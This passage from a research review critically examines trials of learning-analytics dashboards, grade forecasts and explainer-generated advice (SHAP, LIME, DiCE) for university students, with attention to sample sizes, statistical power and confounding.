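| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without experience of AI followed the text almost as often when it led to a wrong answer as when it led to a right one. People with experience were more selective with text, but with bar charts they switched to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones. The researchers did not test the differences between these smaller groups statistically, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, these results provide no evidence that attribution charts reliably help people spot a bad forecast. The teachers who trusted a deliberately wrong explanation had the same difficulty.

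Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones. Participants would have done about as well by copying the AI every time, since it was right 73% of the time. The explanations were supposed to help them do better by catching the AI's mistakes.

One reason may be that many participants barely read the explanations. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the option that went against the data. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

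Students may therefore examine a disappointing forecast closely and accept a welcome one without checking it. Orgill and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2023 study of automated marking by Li and others. When the grader wrongly accepted an answer, students were less likely to notice the mistake and learned less as a result. A student who expects about 65 and sees a forecast of 64.9 has no obvious reason to open the explanation, even if the forecast is far too high.

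## Trials of forecasts and dashboards without explanations

In several trials, students saw a forecast, or data about their own activity, without being told how the features affected the forecast. These results are the baseline that an explanation has to improve on. The larger trials found no effect on grades. These trials differ from tests of dashboards whose advice comes from an explainer, such as *Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels* (Ramaswami, Susnjak and Mathrani, 2023).

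### A dashboard for Java students

*The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance* (Hellings and Haelermans, 2022) reports the most informative trial of a forecast. The trial involved 556 first-year computing students taking an eight-week Java course at a Dutch university of applied sciences in 2015. The researchers randomly assigned 276 of them to get a dashboard and the other 280 to get none. The dashboard showed a predicted grade out of 10, whether the student was likely to pass and how certain that was, progress through the online work, and the averages for the whole year group. A weekly email linked to the dashboard. The forecasts came from models trained on the previous year's students, using their earlier education, specialisation and results in the online work.

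Of the 276 students, 71 never opened the dashboard. The other 205 opened it 18 times on average, and one opened it 203 times. Almost 200 students used it in the second week, but only about 75 a week did from the fourth week on.

Leaving out the 71 would bias the comparison, because students who ignore a dashboard probably differ from those who open it. Hellings and Haelermans therefore compared everyone who was offered the dashboard with everyone who wasn't. To estimate the effect of using it, they essentially divided the difference between these two groups by the share of students who used it. The last column of the table compares users with everyone else, regardless of their randomised group. All figures are in standard deviations and adjusted for students' backgrounds.

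| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Effect of use | Users compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical assignments passed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Average quiz mark | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average mark on mastery exercises | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Exam grade | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Passing the course | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the paper, students who were offered the dashboard got better marks, by about 0.3 points out of 10 on quizzes and 5 or 6 out of 100 on mastery exercises, but they didn't pass significantly more assignments. The quiz gain is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level. The quiz average covers only the quizzes a student took, so it doesn't show whether anyone took more of them. These results support the paper's introduction, which reports an effect on students' online performance but not their behaviour. The abstract instead reports an effect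 on their online behaviour.

The effect on pass rates of offering students the dashboard was too small to distinguish from zero. Students who used it were clearly more likely to pass than everyone else, which would have made the dashboard look successful if the trial had had no control group. Engaged students tend both to open dashboards and to pass courses.

The offer raised exam scores by an estimated 1 point or so out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points lower to 5 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

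Hellings and Haelermans also conclude that the email had no effect of its own, because the estimated effects of offering the dashboard and of using it are almost equal. This doesn't follow, because the estimates are close only because most students in the analysis opened the dashboard. The estimate for use also relies on the assumption that the email affects only students who open the dashboard. The trial can't separate the effects of the email, the forecast, the progress bars and the comparison with other students.

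### Better quiz marks but the same exam grades

Among the 684 students who took the course in 2014, those who did all the online exercises averaged 6.8 out of 10, and the rest averaged 4.8. Some of this gap is probably due to confounding, so it likely overstates how much a dashboard that encourages online work would raise grades. The trial can't show by how much, because the dashboard hardly changed the number of assignments students passed. But it does show that a dashboard built around features that predict grades well can improve some of those features without changing grades.

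One possible reason is that the gain in online marks was too small to show up in the exam. If doing one standard deviation better on the exercises raised the exam grade by half a standard deviation, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations would add about 0.1 to the exam. Hellings and Haelermans calculate that their trial could detect only effects of about 0.23 or more.

Students may also have improved on work that was less relevant to the exam. They had to write a small Java program in the exam, which sounds closer to the practical assignments than to the quizzes, but the assignments were the only part of the online work where they didn't improve. In earlier years, assignments from the second half of the course had been especially closely related to exam results. In the trial, most students had stopped opening the dashboard by then.

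Hellings and Haelermans also suggest that students in both groups realised they had practised too little and made up for it before the exam, which would have hidden a small difference between the groups. They had no record of how long students revised, so this is a guess.

Their preferred explanation is that the dashboard helped some students and harmed others. Using it raised exam grades by 0.24 standard deviations among software engineering students and lowered them by 0.42 among game development students, with no clear effect in the other three specialisations. They think software engineering students may have been more motivated because programming is central to their degree. They call both results significant, but each reaches only the 10% level. If the dashboard had no effect, two or more of the five groups would still reach that level about 8% of the time. The pattern is worth testing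 again, but it is not yet a good enough reason for a university to withhold dashboards from game development students.

The forecasts may have been poor. The online exercises were compulsory in 2014 but optional in 2015, so the model learned from a year when skipping them meant something different. The share of students active online fell from about 70% in the first week to under 50% in the third. Hellings and Haelermans suspect that students lost faith in the dashboard, and they suggest leaving out the predicted grade and showing only facts, such as progress so far.

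Better forecasts might not have been enough, though. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used almost a decade of data to evaluate a system that warns Wisconsin school staff about students at risk of dropping out. It ranked students accurately by risk, yet the evidence that it raised graduation rates was weak, and any increase was in single digits. The warnings went to staff rather than students, but in both cases someone has to act usefully on the forecast.

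### What the forecast adds to a dashboard

To isolate the effect of a forecast, a trial has to compare dashboards with and without one. *Predict or describe?* (Valle, Antonenko and colleagues, 2021) did this in an online statistics course for graduate students at a large American university. The predictive dashboard showed each student's chances of finishing with each letter grade, for example 78% for an A and 21% for a B, and was updated after every weekly quiz. It carried a warning that the forecasts were not fully accurate. The descriptive dashboard showed the student's score in each module beside the class average. A control group had only the standard Canvas display, and all three groups got weekly reminders.

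| | Students | Average exam score | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard display | 69 | 78.5 | 91.9 |
| Descriptive dashboard | 56 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| Predictive dashboard | 54 | 80.9 | 92.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups were small and exam scores varied widely, so the trial could have missed a modest effect from either dashboard. Still, there is no sign that the forecast improved grades more than plain scores did, and the forecast group's average was slightly lower. Students in both groups with dashboards typically opened them only three or four times. The analysis excluded students who never opened theirs, which weakens the randomisation.

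*Social comparison in learning analytics dashboard supporting motivation and academic achievement* (Fleur, van den Bos and Bredeweg, 2023) reports two small Dutch experiments that found a benefit from a dashboard showing students their average grade next to those of nine classmates aiming for a similar final grade. The program picked classmates who were on average slightly ahead, without telling the students. In the first experiment, the dashboard also forecast the final grade, shown as a bell curve that narrowed as marks came in. Students with the dashboard scored 0.45 points higher out of 10 than those without it (p = 0.03), and 3% of them failed, compared with 18% of the others.

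Fleur and colleagues removed the forecast for the second experiment, which they ran in another course. The gain was almost the same, at 0.42 points. They argue from this that the comparison with classmates is enough and the forecast adds nothing to it, but they acknowledge that they didn't test what the forecast contributes.

The acknowledgement is more accurate, because the first experiment had 72 students and the second 62, which makes the difference between the two gains very uncertain. A forecast could have raised or lowered the gain by half a point, and that effect could have gone undetected. The second course was also entirely online because of the pandemic. The researchers excluded 14 students from the second experiment who had been given the dashboard but never opened it, and they used a one-tailed test, which halves the p-value (0.04).

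Neither experiment found any change in how students said they planned and monitored their study, though most designers expect dashboards to work by changing this. Students with the dashboard ended the course caring more about grades than the others did, but this didn't explain their better results, so it is unclear what they did differently. The effect might disappear once students learn how the program chooses their classmates.

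### Activity data with and without advice

A much larger trial, published in 2025, tested dashboards without forecasts. In 2023, it randomly assigned 8,745 learners in a 14-week online course on supply chain analytics to three groups. One group had no dashboard. The second saw how many videos and practice problems they had completed compared with successful learners in earlier years, along with a countdown, a weekly streak and general encouragement. The third saw the same data with messages that depended on their progress and suggested what to do next.

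| | No dashboard | Data only | Data and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 2,886 | 2,952 | 2,907 |
| Paid for the certificate track | 15.7% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Average hours in the course | 10.8 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Median hours in the course | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average final grade, paying learners only | 39% | 35% | 37% |

The data alone made no measurable difference. Adding advice led about 2 or 3 more learners in every 100 to pay, which is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because paying is a real commitment. The evidence for the extra hours is weaker. Half of the learners in every group spent less than 30 minutes in the course, so a few very active people can move the average, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values.

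Final grades didn't differ significantly, but the comparison is hard to interpret because only paying learners could take the exam, and the advice changed who paid. Roughly one in eight of the paying learners in the advice group might not have paid without it. If these learners were less prepared than the rest, they would have lowered the group's average even if the advice helped everyone else. The trial therefore provides no evidence that advice raised grades, but it isn't strong evidence that advice can't raise them.

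Advice also affects what students say they will do. Giorgashvili, Jivet and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Learners' Self-reflection and Intended Actions After Consulting Learning Analytics Dashboards*, studied trainee teachers at two German universities in an online course in 2020–21. A randomly chosen group saw scores for four aspects of their own study behaviour, such as planning and checking answers, with hints on how to improve. The others saw class averages and a general text. After each of three units, students wrote what they would change, and the researchers coded 1,251 of these responses from 417 students.

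Students with personal feedback planned more specific changes than those with general feedback. They mentioned checking their quiz answers in 46.5% of their texts, compared with 16.3% in the general-feedback group. Students with general feedback more often wrote that they would just work through the material, perhaps faster or with more focus. Students also tended to repeat the hints they received. The odds of mentioning the assignment instructions were about seven times as high among students whose dashboard had included a hint to follow them.

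The hints may also have drawn attention away from other problems. Planning came up in 275 of the 582 texts by students with general feedback, but in only 173 of the 669 texts by those with personal feedback. The dashboard rarely advised students to start earlier, giving that hint to only 4 to 20 students per unit. Concentration came up in about 1% of the personal feedback group's texts, compared with 13% of the other group's. A grade forecast shown with three attributions could narrow a student's plans in the same way, even if those three features are not what the student most needs to change.

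Giorgashvili and colleagues measured only intentions, and some students may have copied a hint because they had to write something. The study also included only students who wrote a text for every unit, and they were probably more conscientious than average.

A university can give useful advice without a dashboard. Delavande, Del Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Expectations about the Productivity of Effort and Academic Outcomes*, randomly gave some undergraduates at a British university information meant to strengthen their belief that effort improves results. The information raised first-year exam grades by 0.10 standard deviations, with larger gains for men, and the main results were similar at another British university. Rury and Carrell (2023), in *Knowing What It Takes*, told students in a large economics course how study time had related to results in earlier years. Those students then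 studied more, by 12.6% over the first two to three weeks according to one version of the study.

Plain information of this kind had an effect of only 0.10, but none of the forecast trials has shown that a forecast does better. The Java trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. Rury and Carrell's message was based on an association between study time and results, so it may have overstated how much an extra hour of study helps.

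### The wider evidence on dashboards

*Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies of how dashboards affect students and found no evidence that dashboards improve achievement. Of 34 results on achievement, 26 were negligible or small. Most of the larger effects had another likely cause. For example, some studies compared students who used a dashboard with students who didn't, and one compared children learning on a computer with children using pen and paper. Nearly all the large effects came from small samples.

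The results were better for participation, with five of nine studies finding medium or large effects on measures such as visits to the course website or discussion posts. Dashboards may get students more involved, or students may do more of whatever the dashboard counts.

The review also has the problem it criticises. It lists the Java trial as a randomised trial with an effect of 0.31 on passing, but the randomised comparison gives 0.01. The listed figure is close to the 0.34 that the trial found when comparing users with everyone else, before adjusting for background. Correcting the figure strengthens the review's main conclusion. Kaliisa and colleagues also write that they found no well-powered, properly randomised study, although their list includes a randomised trial with 3,188 learners, which found effects below 0.1 on passing and on quizzes submitted.

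In slides for the Society for Learning Analytics Research in February 2025, Kaliisa and colleagues repeat that good evidence is lacking, but add that this doesn't prove dashboards have no effect. They propose asking which students benefit, since an average can hide gains for some and losses for others. This is sensible if researchers name the groups in advance and recruit enough students in each. Otherwise it will produce more findings that nobody can distinguish from chance, like the one about game developers.

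Newer work hasn't changed the overall findings much. In *Can theory-driven learning analytics dashboard enhance human-AI collaboration in writing learning?* (2025), students with a dashboard improved from 81 to 90 on a test of academic writing, significantly more than those without one. But the average score across both groups hardly changed, so the students without a dashboard must have got worse. Their decline accounts for much of the difference between the groups, and it is odd after a period of instruction. García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza (2026), in *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance*, examined 19 systematic reviews of learning analytics and found notable shortcomings in the reviews themselves.

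### Whether low forecasts discourage students

The best experimental evidence on Nagy and Molontay's worry about self-fulfilling forecasts comes from the statistics course that Valle and colleagues studied. At the start and end of the semester, students rated how much they wanted to learn the material for its own sake, on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect of the forecast depended on where they started:

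| Interest at the start | Difference at the end, compared with the standard display |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.86 |
| 4 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.10 |

The forecast therefore seems to have reduced interest among students who had little to begin with, while the descriptive dashboard had no significant effect. Similarly, the paper's model predicts that the forecast led to a small fall in anxiety about interpreting statistics for students who started out calm and a rise for those who were already anxious, although the abstract says that the forecast reduced this anxiety. The evidence that the effect differed between calm and anxious students was borderline (p = 0.053).

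These results concern students with low interest, not students with low forecasts. The average quiz score was 92, so few students can have seen a very bad forecast. Valle and colleagues also tested a dozen measures of motivation and anxiety, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

Other studies suggest that students cope well with bad news. The University of Michigan describes interviews with 47 undergraduates who tried simulated dashboards. The dashboards placed half of them in the top 10% of the class and half in the bottom 5%, whatever their real grades. According to the news site Campus Technology (2017), those told they were doing poorly were more likely to find the feedback useful. Students whose real grades were low were also more likely to switch on a summary of their feedback, check it regularly and act on it at once. But the rankings were simulated and had no consequences,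 so students could take a low one calmly.

Fleur and colleagues cite two studies of real courses with different results. Russell and others found that a dashboard with predicted grades did not harm at-risk students and even helped them persevere, judging by their questionnaire answers. Lim and others found that most of the students they interviewed had negative feelings about being compared with the class average, though many had positive ones too. The students' measured motivation was no lower than a control group's, so feeling bad about a dashboard may not lead students to study less.

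The order of positive and negative feedback may affect motivation. In an experiment with feedback on practice questions, students who got the negative part first lost motivation for the exam and didn't regain it after hearing the positive part, while those who heard the positive part first had no such loss. A dashboard could apply this simply by listing what raised a forecast before what lowered it, though the students in that experiment didn't see forecasts.

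A forecast that is too high could also lead a student who was working hard out of worry to study less and do worse. Azmat and others (2019) studied a Spanish university where most students underestimated their rank. Learning that they were doing better than they thought could reduce these students' effort and harm their results.

None of the forecast trials reports results separately for students with low forecasts, so they can't show whether a low forecast lowers grades. Universities with dashboards like the Dutch one could find out from their own records. When a program labels each student as likely to pass or likely to fail, they could compare students just above and just below the cut-off, who are almost identical but get opposite messages. Kaliisa and colleagues recommend this method, called regression discontinuity, for dashboards in general. If the students just below the cut-off went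 on to do worse, the label would be the likely cause, but the comparison would need many students close to the cut-off.

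## Trials in which explanations shaped the feedback

In other trials, an explainer's output helped determine what feedback students received. Most of these students saw advice that a program had derived from an attribution, but not the attribution itself, so the trials mainly test whether explainers are useful for choosing advice.

### SHAP against simple rules

In the most direct comparison, *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students* (2022), Hur, Lee and colleagues built a short online course for students who had taken at most one college statistics course. The course had 12 topics, each with a reading and a three-question quiz. Students took a test, studied the topics in any order for up to 60 minutes, and then took a very similar test. Each test had one question per topic, so each question was worth 8.3 points out of 100.

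A model forecast the final score from 25 features: the score on the first test, the 12 quiz scores and the time spent on each of the 12 readings. After 30, 40 and 50 minutes, the website calculated the student's SHAP values and recommended the topic with the most negative one. Students who wanted to finish early got a recommendation before they could go on to the test. These are some of one student's figures:

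| Feature | Student's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first test | 50% | +2.5 |
| Reading time, topic 6 | 658 seconds | +3.7 |
| Reading time, topic 7 | 0 seconds | −3.9 |
| Reading time, topic 8 | 0 seconds | −6.2 |

The website chose topic 8 for this student. The message mentioned that the suggestion came from a prediction of the student's test score but didn't include the SHAP values.

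Hur and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of two kinds of advice. The comparison group's advice came from two rules. The website suggested the next topic the student hadn't opened or, if the student had opened them all, the topic with the shortest reading time. Every student got advice, so the trial can't show whether either kind is better than none.

| | SHAP advice | Rule-based advice | p-value |
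|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 | |
| Average score before | 50.2 | 47.1 | |
| Average score after | 61.1 | 65.1 | |
| Average gain | 10.88 | 18.03 | 0.058 |
| Quiz retakes per student | 1.58 | 1.05 | 0.110 |
| Texts reread per student | 15.4 | 11.5 | 0.240 |

Hur and colleagues expected the SHAP group to learn more, but the rules group gained 7.15 points more, the equivalent of a little less than one question. Their conclusion that the two kinds of advice helped students to a similar degree doesn't follow from a difference that narrowly missed significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost 15 points in favour of the rules to less than half a point in favour of SHAP, so the rules could have been much better.

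The trial isn't strong evidence against SHAP either. The SHAP group started 3 points ahead, and a group that starts lower tends to gain more, because some of its low scores were bad luck. On the final test, the rules group scored only 4 points higher, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.36).

Ten students in the SHAP group saw only one message, as did three in the other group. These students had probably decided to finish before the first message was due at 30 minutes, and the paper's figures suggest that none of them resumed studying. They hadn't yet seen the SHAP advice, so it can't have made them stop, but their short sessions may explain part of the SHAP group's smaller gain.

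The students with SHAP advice retook more quizzes and reread more material, as Hur and colleagues had hoped, but neither difference was significant. The paper interprets its Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, as weak evidence that the SHAP group reviewed more, but this is probably a mistake. The factor is larger for rereading (2.26) than for quiz retakes (1.35), although rereading is the weaker result. Because both comparisons use the same students, a factor in favour of a difference can't be larger for the weaker result, so both factors are more likely to be weak evidence of no difference.

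Students in both groups also departed from the menu order more often after the first message. The share of their choices that did so rose from about 55% to 71% in the group with rules and 73% in the group with SHAP. This might have happened without any advice, because students who have worked through most of the menu have to go back to earlier topics to keep studying.

SHAP may not have chosen better topics than the rules did, partly because the model learned from only 58 students. Its typical error was 15 points, only slightly better than the error of about 18 points from guessing the average score for everyone.

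The two methods may also have given much the same advice. The student in the example had read neither topic 7 nor topic 8. The rules would have suggested topic 7, or an earlier topic if the student had skipped one, and SHAP suggested topic 8. SHAP's advice could be better here only if the model correctly estimated which unread topic would help this student more, and 58 students are very few to learn that from. Motivation may also explain part of the −6.2 for topic 8, because the more motivated students probably read more and scored higher.

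A long course might suit SHAP better. In a one-hour session, "read what you haven't read yet" is good advice for almost anyone, but it doesn't help a student who has read everything and still has a low forecast.

### How many students a trial needs

With 36 or 37 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and aims for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level. The number of students it needs in each group is about

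n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

The gains in the statistics course had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so an effect of 0.66 is more than 10 points, which is a lot to expect from a few short messages. An effect of 0.2 would be about 3 points. That might be worthwhile for a university, since the messages cost almost nothing to send, but a trial of this size has only about a 14% chance of detecting an effect that small.

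A small trial that finds a significant effect will probably overestimate it. With groups of 36 and 37 students, a difference has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size.

Explanations may well have effects smaller than 0.2. In the decision-making studies that Haag combined, adding an explanation to a prediction had a benefit of 0.09. A trial would need about 1,940 students in each group to detect an effect of that size on grades.

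Few courses have that many students, but researchers need fewer if they adjust for scores on an earlier test. If those scores correlate at r with the final scores, the adjustment multiplies the required number of students by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2 falls from 393 per group to about 250. Researchers can also repeat a trial in several courses or years and combine the results, as long as they assign students at random within each course.

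### Two trials in Stockholm

In 2021, Afzaal and colleagues offered their dashboard to 56 students on a 12-week programming course at Stockholm University. When the model forecast a poor result on the next quiz or assignment, LIME identified the features that contributed most, and a search changed their values until the forecast improved. The dashboard turned these changes into a list of tasks, each marked as high or low priority.

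Students chose whether to use it. Thirty-four opened it at least once, and 24 used it throughout the course. The researchers then compared 20 students picked at random from those who had used it between two quizzes with 20 picked at random from those who hadn't. Because students had chosen for themselves whether to use it, the users may still have been keener than the others.

The users' scores improved significantly from the first quiz to the second (p = 0.0001), while the other students' change was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Afzaal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the dashboard worked, but they tested each group's change separately and didn't test whether one group improved more than the other.

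The number of recommendations a student followed also had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's final exam score, though motivation alone could produce this.

A second Stockholm trial, in autumn 2021, provides much better evidence. From the third week of a ten-week programming course, the researchers gave a new version of the dashboard to a randomly chosen half of the 356 students. Each student set a goal, such as becoming a high achiever. DiCE then found three sets of changes that would raise the forecast to that level, and the program chose the set with the highest predicted chance of success. Students saw a list of tasks with target scores, ordered by how much each task alone would move the forecast. They also saw their progress and a forecast of low, middle or high achievement.

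Students with the dashboard averaged 201.6 out of 300 on the final exam, compared with 186.9 for those without it (p = 0.022). If this comparison includes all 356 students, the difference is 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.45). This is the best evidence among the trials described here that advice from an explainer can raise grades, though the true effect could be very small.

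The Dutch dashboard for Java students, with a forecast but no explainer, had an estimated effect of only 0.03 on exam grades. The gap between the two trials may not be due to the explainer, because both estimates are uncertain enough for chance to explain it, and the dashboards differed in many other ways.

It is also unclear whether all students stayed in their randomly assigned groups. The published comparison is between students who used the dashboard and students who did not, with all 178 students who had access counted as users. It would be unusual for all of them to have used it, since about a quarter of the Dutch students never opened theirs. If the researchers left out students who had access but didn't use the dashboard, some of the difference could be due to motivation.

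Among students with the dashboard, the number of tasks completed correlated at 0.82 with the exam score. A task counted as complete only if the student reached the target score, so the number of completed tasks partly measures how good the student already was at programming. Such a correlation can therefore be misleading. In this trial, completing one standard deviation more tasks went with about 50 extra points in the exam, more than three times the average benefit of having the dashboard.

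The trial compared exam scores but not how the two groups studied, so it can't show what the dashboard changed. Students may have worked on the recommended tasks, or setting a goal may have led them to work harder in general.

The dashboard may have suited stronger students better. Its model learned only from 446 students who had passed the course and participated actively the year before. Of the 87 students who commented on time management in a survey, 50 were critical. Some of them wanted deadlines or a schedule, which students with weak self-regulation probably need most.

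### Before and after a dashboard

Researchers invited about 500 students on five courses at Massey University in New Zealand to try a dashboard called SensEnablr, and only 30 accepted. *Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels* compares these volunteers with their own earlier behaviour. The dashboard's model was trained on data from 4,000 past students. It classified each volunteer's risk of finishing with 60% or less as high or low, and was right about 78% of the time in tests.

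SensEnablr explained the forecast with a short ranking of the most important features and an if-then rule for the individual student. It also used a counterfactual search, limited to features the student could change, to generate advice.

The volunteers averaged 115 actions on Moodle in the 15 days before using the dashboard and 213 in the 15 days after (p = 0.033). Over a further 15 days, the increase was no longer significant.

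Activity rose by 85% for about two weeks, but without a control group it is hard to say why. Students may open a dashboard when they start an assignment, and they would use Moodle more then anyway. The researchers point out that the volunteers came from several courses and began using the dashboard at different times, so a single deadline can't explain the rise. But each student may still have opened it at a busy time.

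The share of volunteers predicted to be at high risk also fell, from 59% in week 4, before they had access, to 39% in week 6. This isn't good evidence of learning, because Moodle activity is one of the model's features, and more activity can lower the predicted risk by itself.

In the survey, 87% of students agreed that the reasons for their forecast were a useful insight, but two-thirds did not agree that the dashboard made clear how it had reached the forecast. The content of the explanations may have added to the confusion, because the features with the most influence on the model were mainly marks from previous courses and from assignments already handed in. Students could not change those marks, so the advice had to concern something else.

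The dashboard scored 70.5 out of 100 for usability, and the researchers treat anything above 68 as good. The standard questionnaire alternates between favourable and unfavourable statements and scores them in opposite directions, but the researchers used ten favourable statements. Under the usual scoring, a student who strongly agreed with all ten would give the dashboard only 50, so the score doesn't show whether it was easy to use.

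*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Transparent Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (2026) describes a similar comparison involving 132 students on three online courses at a Romanian university in 2023–24. Their dashboard showed how indicators such as platform activity and assignment submission contributed to a predicted performance category. After its introduction, the share of assignments handed in on time rose from 72% to 80%, and regular access to the platform rose by 12% among previously inactive students.

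The second figure is especially hard to interpret because students selected for low activity tend to become more active without any help, an effect called regression to the mean. Some of them were ill or busy when the researchers first measured their activity, and later return to their usual habits. Instructors also used the dashboard in discussions with students about what the course expected of them, rather than leaving students to use it alone, and these discussions may have improved punctuality more than the charts did.

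Several of the ten students interviewed said they had changed their routines, for example by using the materials more consistently. Others found it hard to interpret several indicators at once. These accounts are useful to a designer, but they can't establish how much of the change the explanations caused.

### Explanation, recommendation and reminder

The dashboards in Stockholm, New Zealand and Romania combined a forecast with explanations or recommendations and also reminded students about the course, so their results don't show which part helped.

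Günther and colleagues avoid some of this confusion at Bamberg because their system shows students study instructions but not the forecast. They planned one experiment in a bachelor's course in summer 2022 and another in a master's course the following winter. For the first six weeks, the platform records how everyone studies without giving feedback. Then only one of two groups gets the instructions.

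This allows the researchers to compare changes in behaviour as well as final results. Suppose the group with instructions goes from four hours of study a week to six, while the other group goes from four to five because the exam is approaching. The estimated effect is one hour a week, the difference between the two increases. The researchers also count how many students take the exam, which matters because an average exam score leaves out everyone who didn't turn up. But the comparison group gets no message at all, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the instructions' content from the effect of being reminded to study.

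The table compares what students received in each trial.

| Trial | Main group | Comparison | How students entered the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois statistics course | Topic chosen by SHAP, mention of a predicted score | Topic chosen by rules, with no prediction | At random |
| First Stockholm trial | Forecast, progress, tasks | Students who didn't use the dashboard | By their own choice |
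| Second Stockholm trial | Goal, forecast, progress, tasks | No dashboard | At random |
| Massey | Forecast, explanation, advice, comparison with classmates | The same students earlier | Volunteers only |
| Bamberg | Study instructions | No feedback | Treatment and control groups |
| Romania | Indicators, explanation, talks with instructors | Before the dashboard | No separate control group |

None of these comparisons shows what an explanation adds to a forecast. Even in the Illinois trial, the SHAP group got both a different choice of topic and a different reason for it, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A student might take "our system predicts your score" more seriously than "you have spent little time on this topic", or might trust it less.

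A university could separate the parts by sending the same weekly email, with the same forecast, to four random groups:

| | No recommended tasks | Recommended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No attributions** | Forecast only | Forecast and tasks |
| **Attributions** | Forecast and attributions | Forecast, attributions and tasks |

The reminder and the forecast are then the same for everyone. The university estimates the effect of attributions by comparing the two groups in the bottom row with the two in the top row, and the effect of the tasks by comparing the columns. Because every student counts in both comparisons, 786 students are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 for each. Testing whether attributions work better alongside tasks would take far more students.

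This design wouldn't show whether the explainer had chosen good tasks. To test that, the university could give some students tasks picked at random from those they hadn't finished. If these students did just as well, the benefit would come from having a short list, which a much simpler program could produce.

### Explaining feedback on students' work

In some experiments, both groups get help from an AI system, and only one group also gets explanations of its output. This design comes closer to testing the effect of explanations alone, but the explanations are for AI feedback or answers, not predicted grades.

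In *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, Angxuan Chen (2025) randomly assigned 39 university students, all non-native English speakers, to two versions of a writing dashboard. They worked with a chatbot to write an abstract for a research paper on music education. Both versions scored the text on qualities such as logical coherence and showed which parts were incomplete. In the full version, which 22 students used, clicking a score opened the language model's written reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Students could then ask questions about any part of it.

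Afterwards, the students with the full version averaged 90% on a ten-question test about writing abstracts, compared with 82% for the others (p = 0.026). Their abstracts were not significantly better, scoring 15.7 points out of 21 compared with 14.9 (p = 0.52). Chen concludes that explanations encourage deeper learning even when they don't improve the immediate task.

This is possible, but the gain in knowledge was less than one question out of ten, and the students took the test only at the end, so the groups may have differed in what they knew beforehand. The study was also too small to reliably detect differences in abstract quality smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The full version combined reasons with suggestions and a chance to ask questions, so the reasons alone may not have produced the gain.

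*Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (Tianyi Chen, 2026) has a better comparison. It reports preliminary results from 72 undergraduates learning the programming language R in three online sessions of about 30 minutes. Groups of 24 had no AI help, an AI assistant that gave short answers, or one that gave its answers in steps.

For example, a student might ask why R can't calculate the average of a list of numbers. The first assistant gave the corrected command and said briefly that this was the fix. The second explained that the list had a missing value, that R carries missing values through a calculation by default, and how the corrected command changes this.

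| Comparison | Understanding | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Steps compared with no AI | +3.53 (p = 0.025) | +8.62 (p = 0.024) |
| Steps compared with short answers | +3.37 (p = 0.031) | +3.86 (p = 0.453) |
| Short answers compared with no AI | +0.16 (p = 0.992) | +4.76 (p = 0.275) |

The figures are differences in points, adjusted for students' starting scores. The steps improved understanding by roughly 0.75 standard deviations compared with short answers. In such small groups, only a large difference could be statistically significant, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Engagement, measured by combining a questionnaire with records such as the number of interactions and time on task, did not clearly differ between the two AI groups, so the result doesn't suggest that the steps led students to put in more work.

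The result makes sense, because the steps taught the students what they were tested on. They had to predict what a piece of code would do and explain why, and the assistant had been showing them how to reason about code. The explanations in the writing dashboard had the same advantage, since they described what makes a good abstract.

A SHAP value such as "Quizzes attempted: −6" explains how a model reached a forecast, but it doesn't teach any statistics or programming. These experiments therefore support explaining a student's quiz mistakes more than explaining the forecast. A dashboard could do both by linking the topic behind a low forecast to a worked solution to a question the student got wrong.

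A larger experiment shows that people can overestimate what an explanation has taught them. For *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) recruited 573 people from a website for paid online tasks. Participants guessed whether each of ten street photos came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each guess, they saw an AI system's answer but not the true one. The system had been right 88% of the time in tests. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw which parts of the photo LIME had marked as important, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg.

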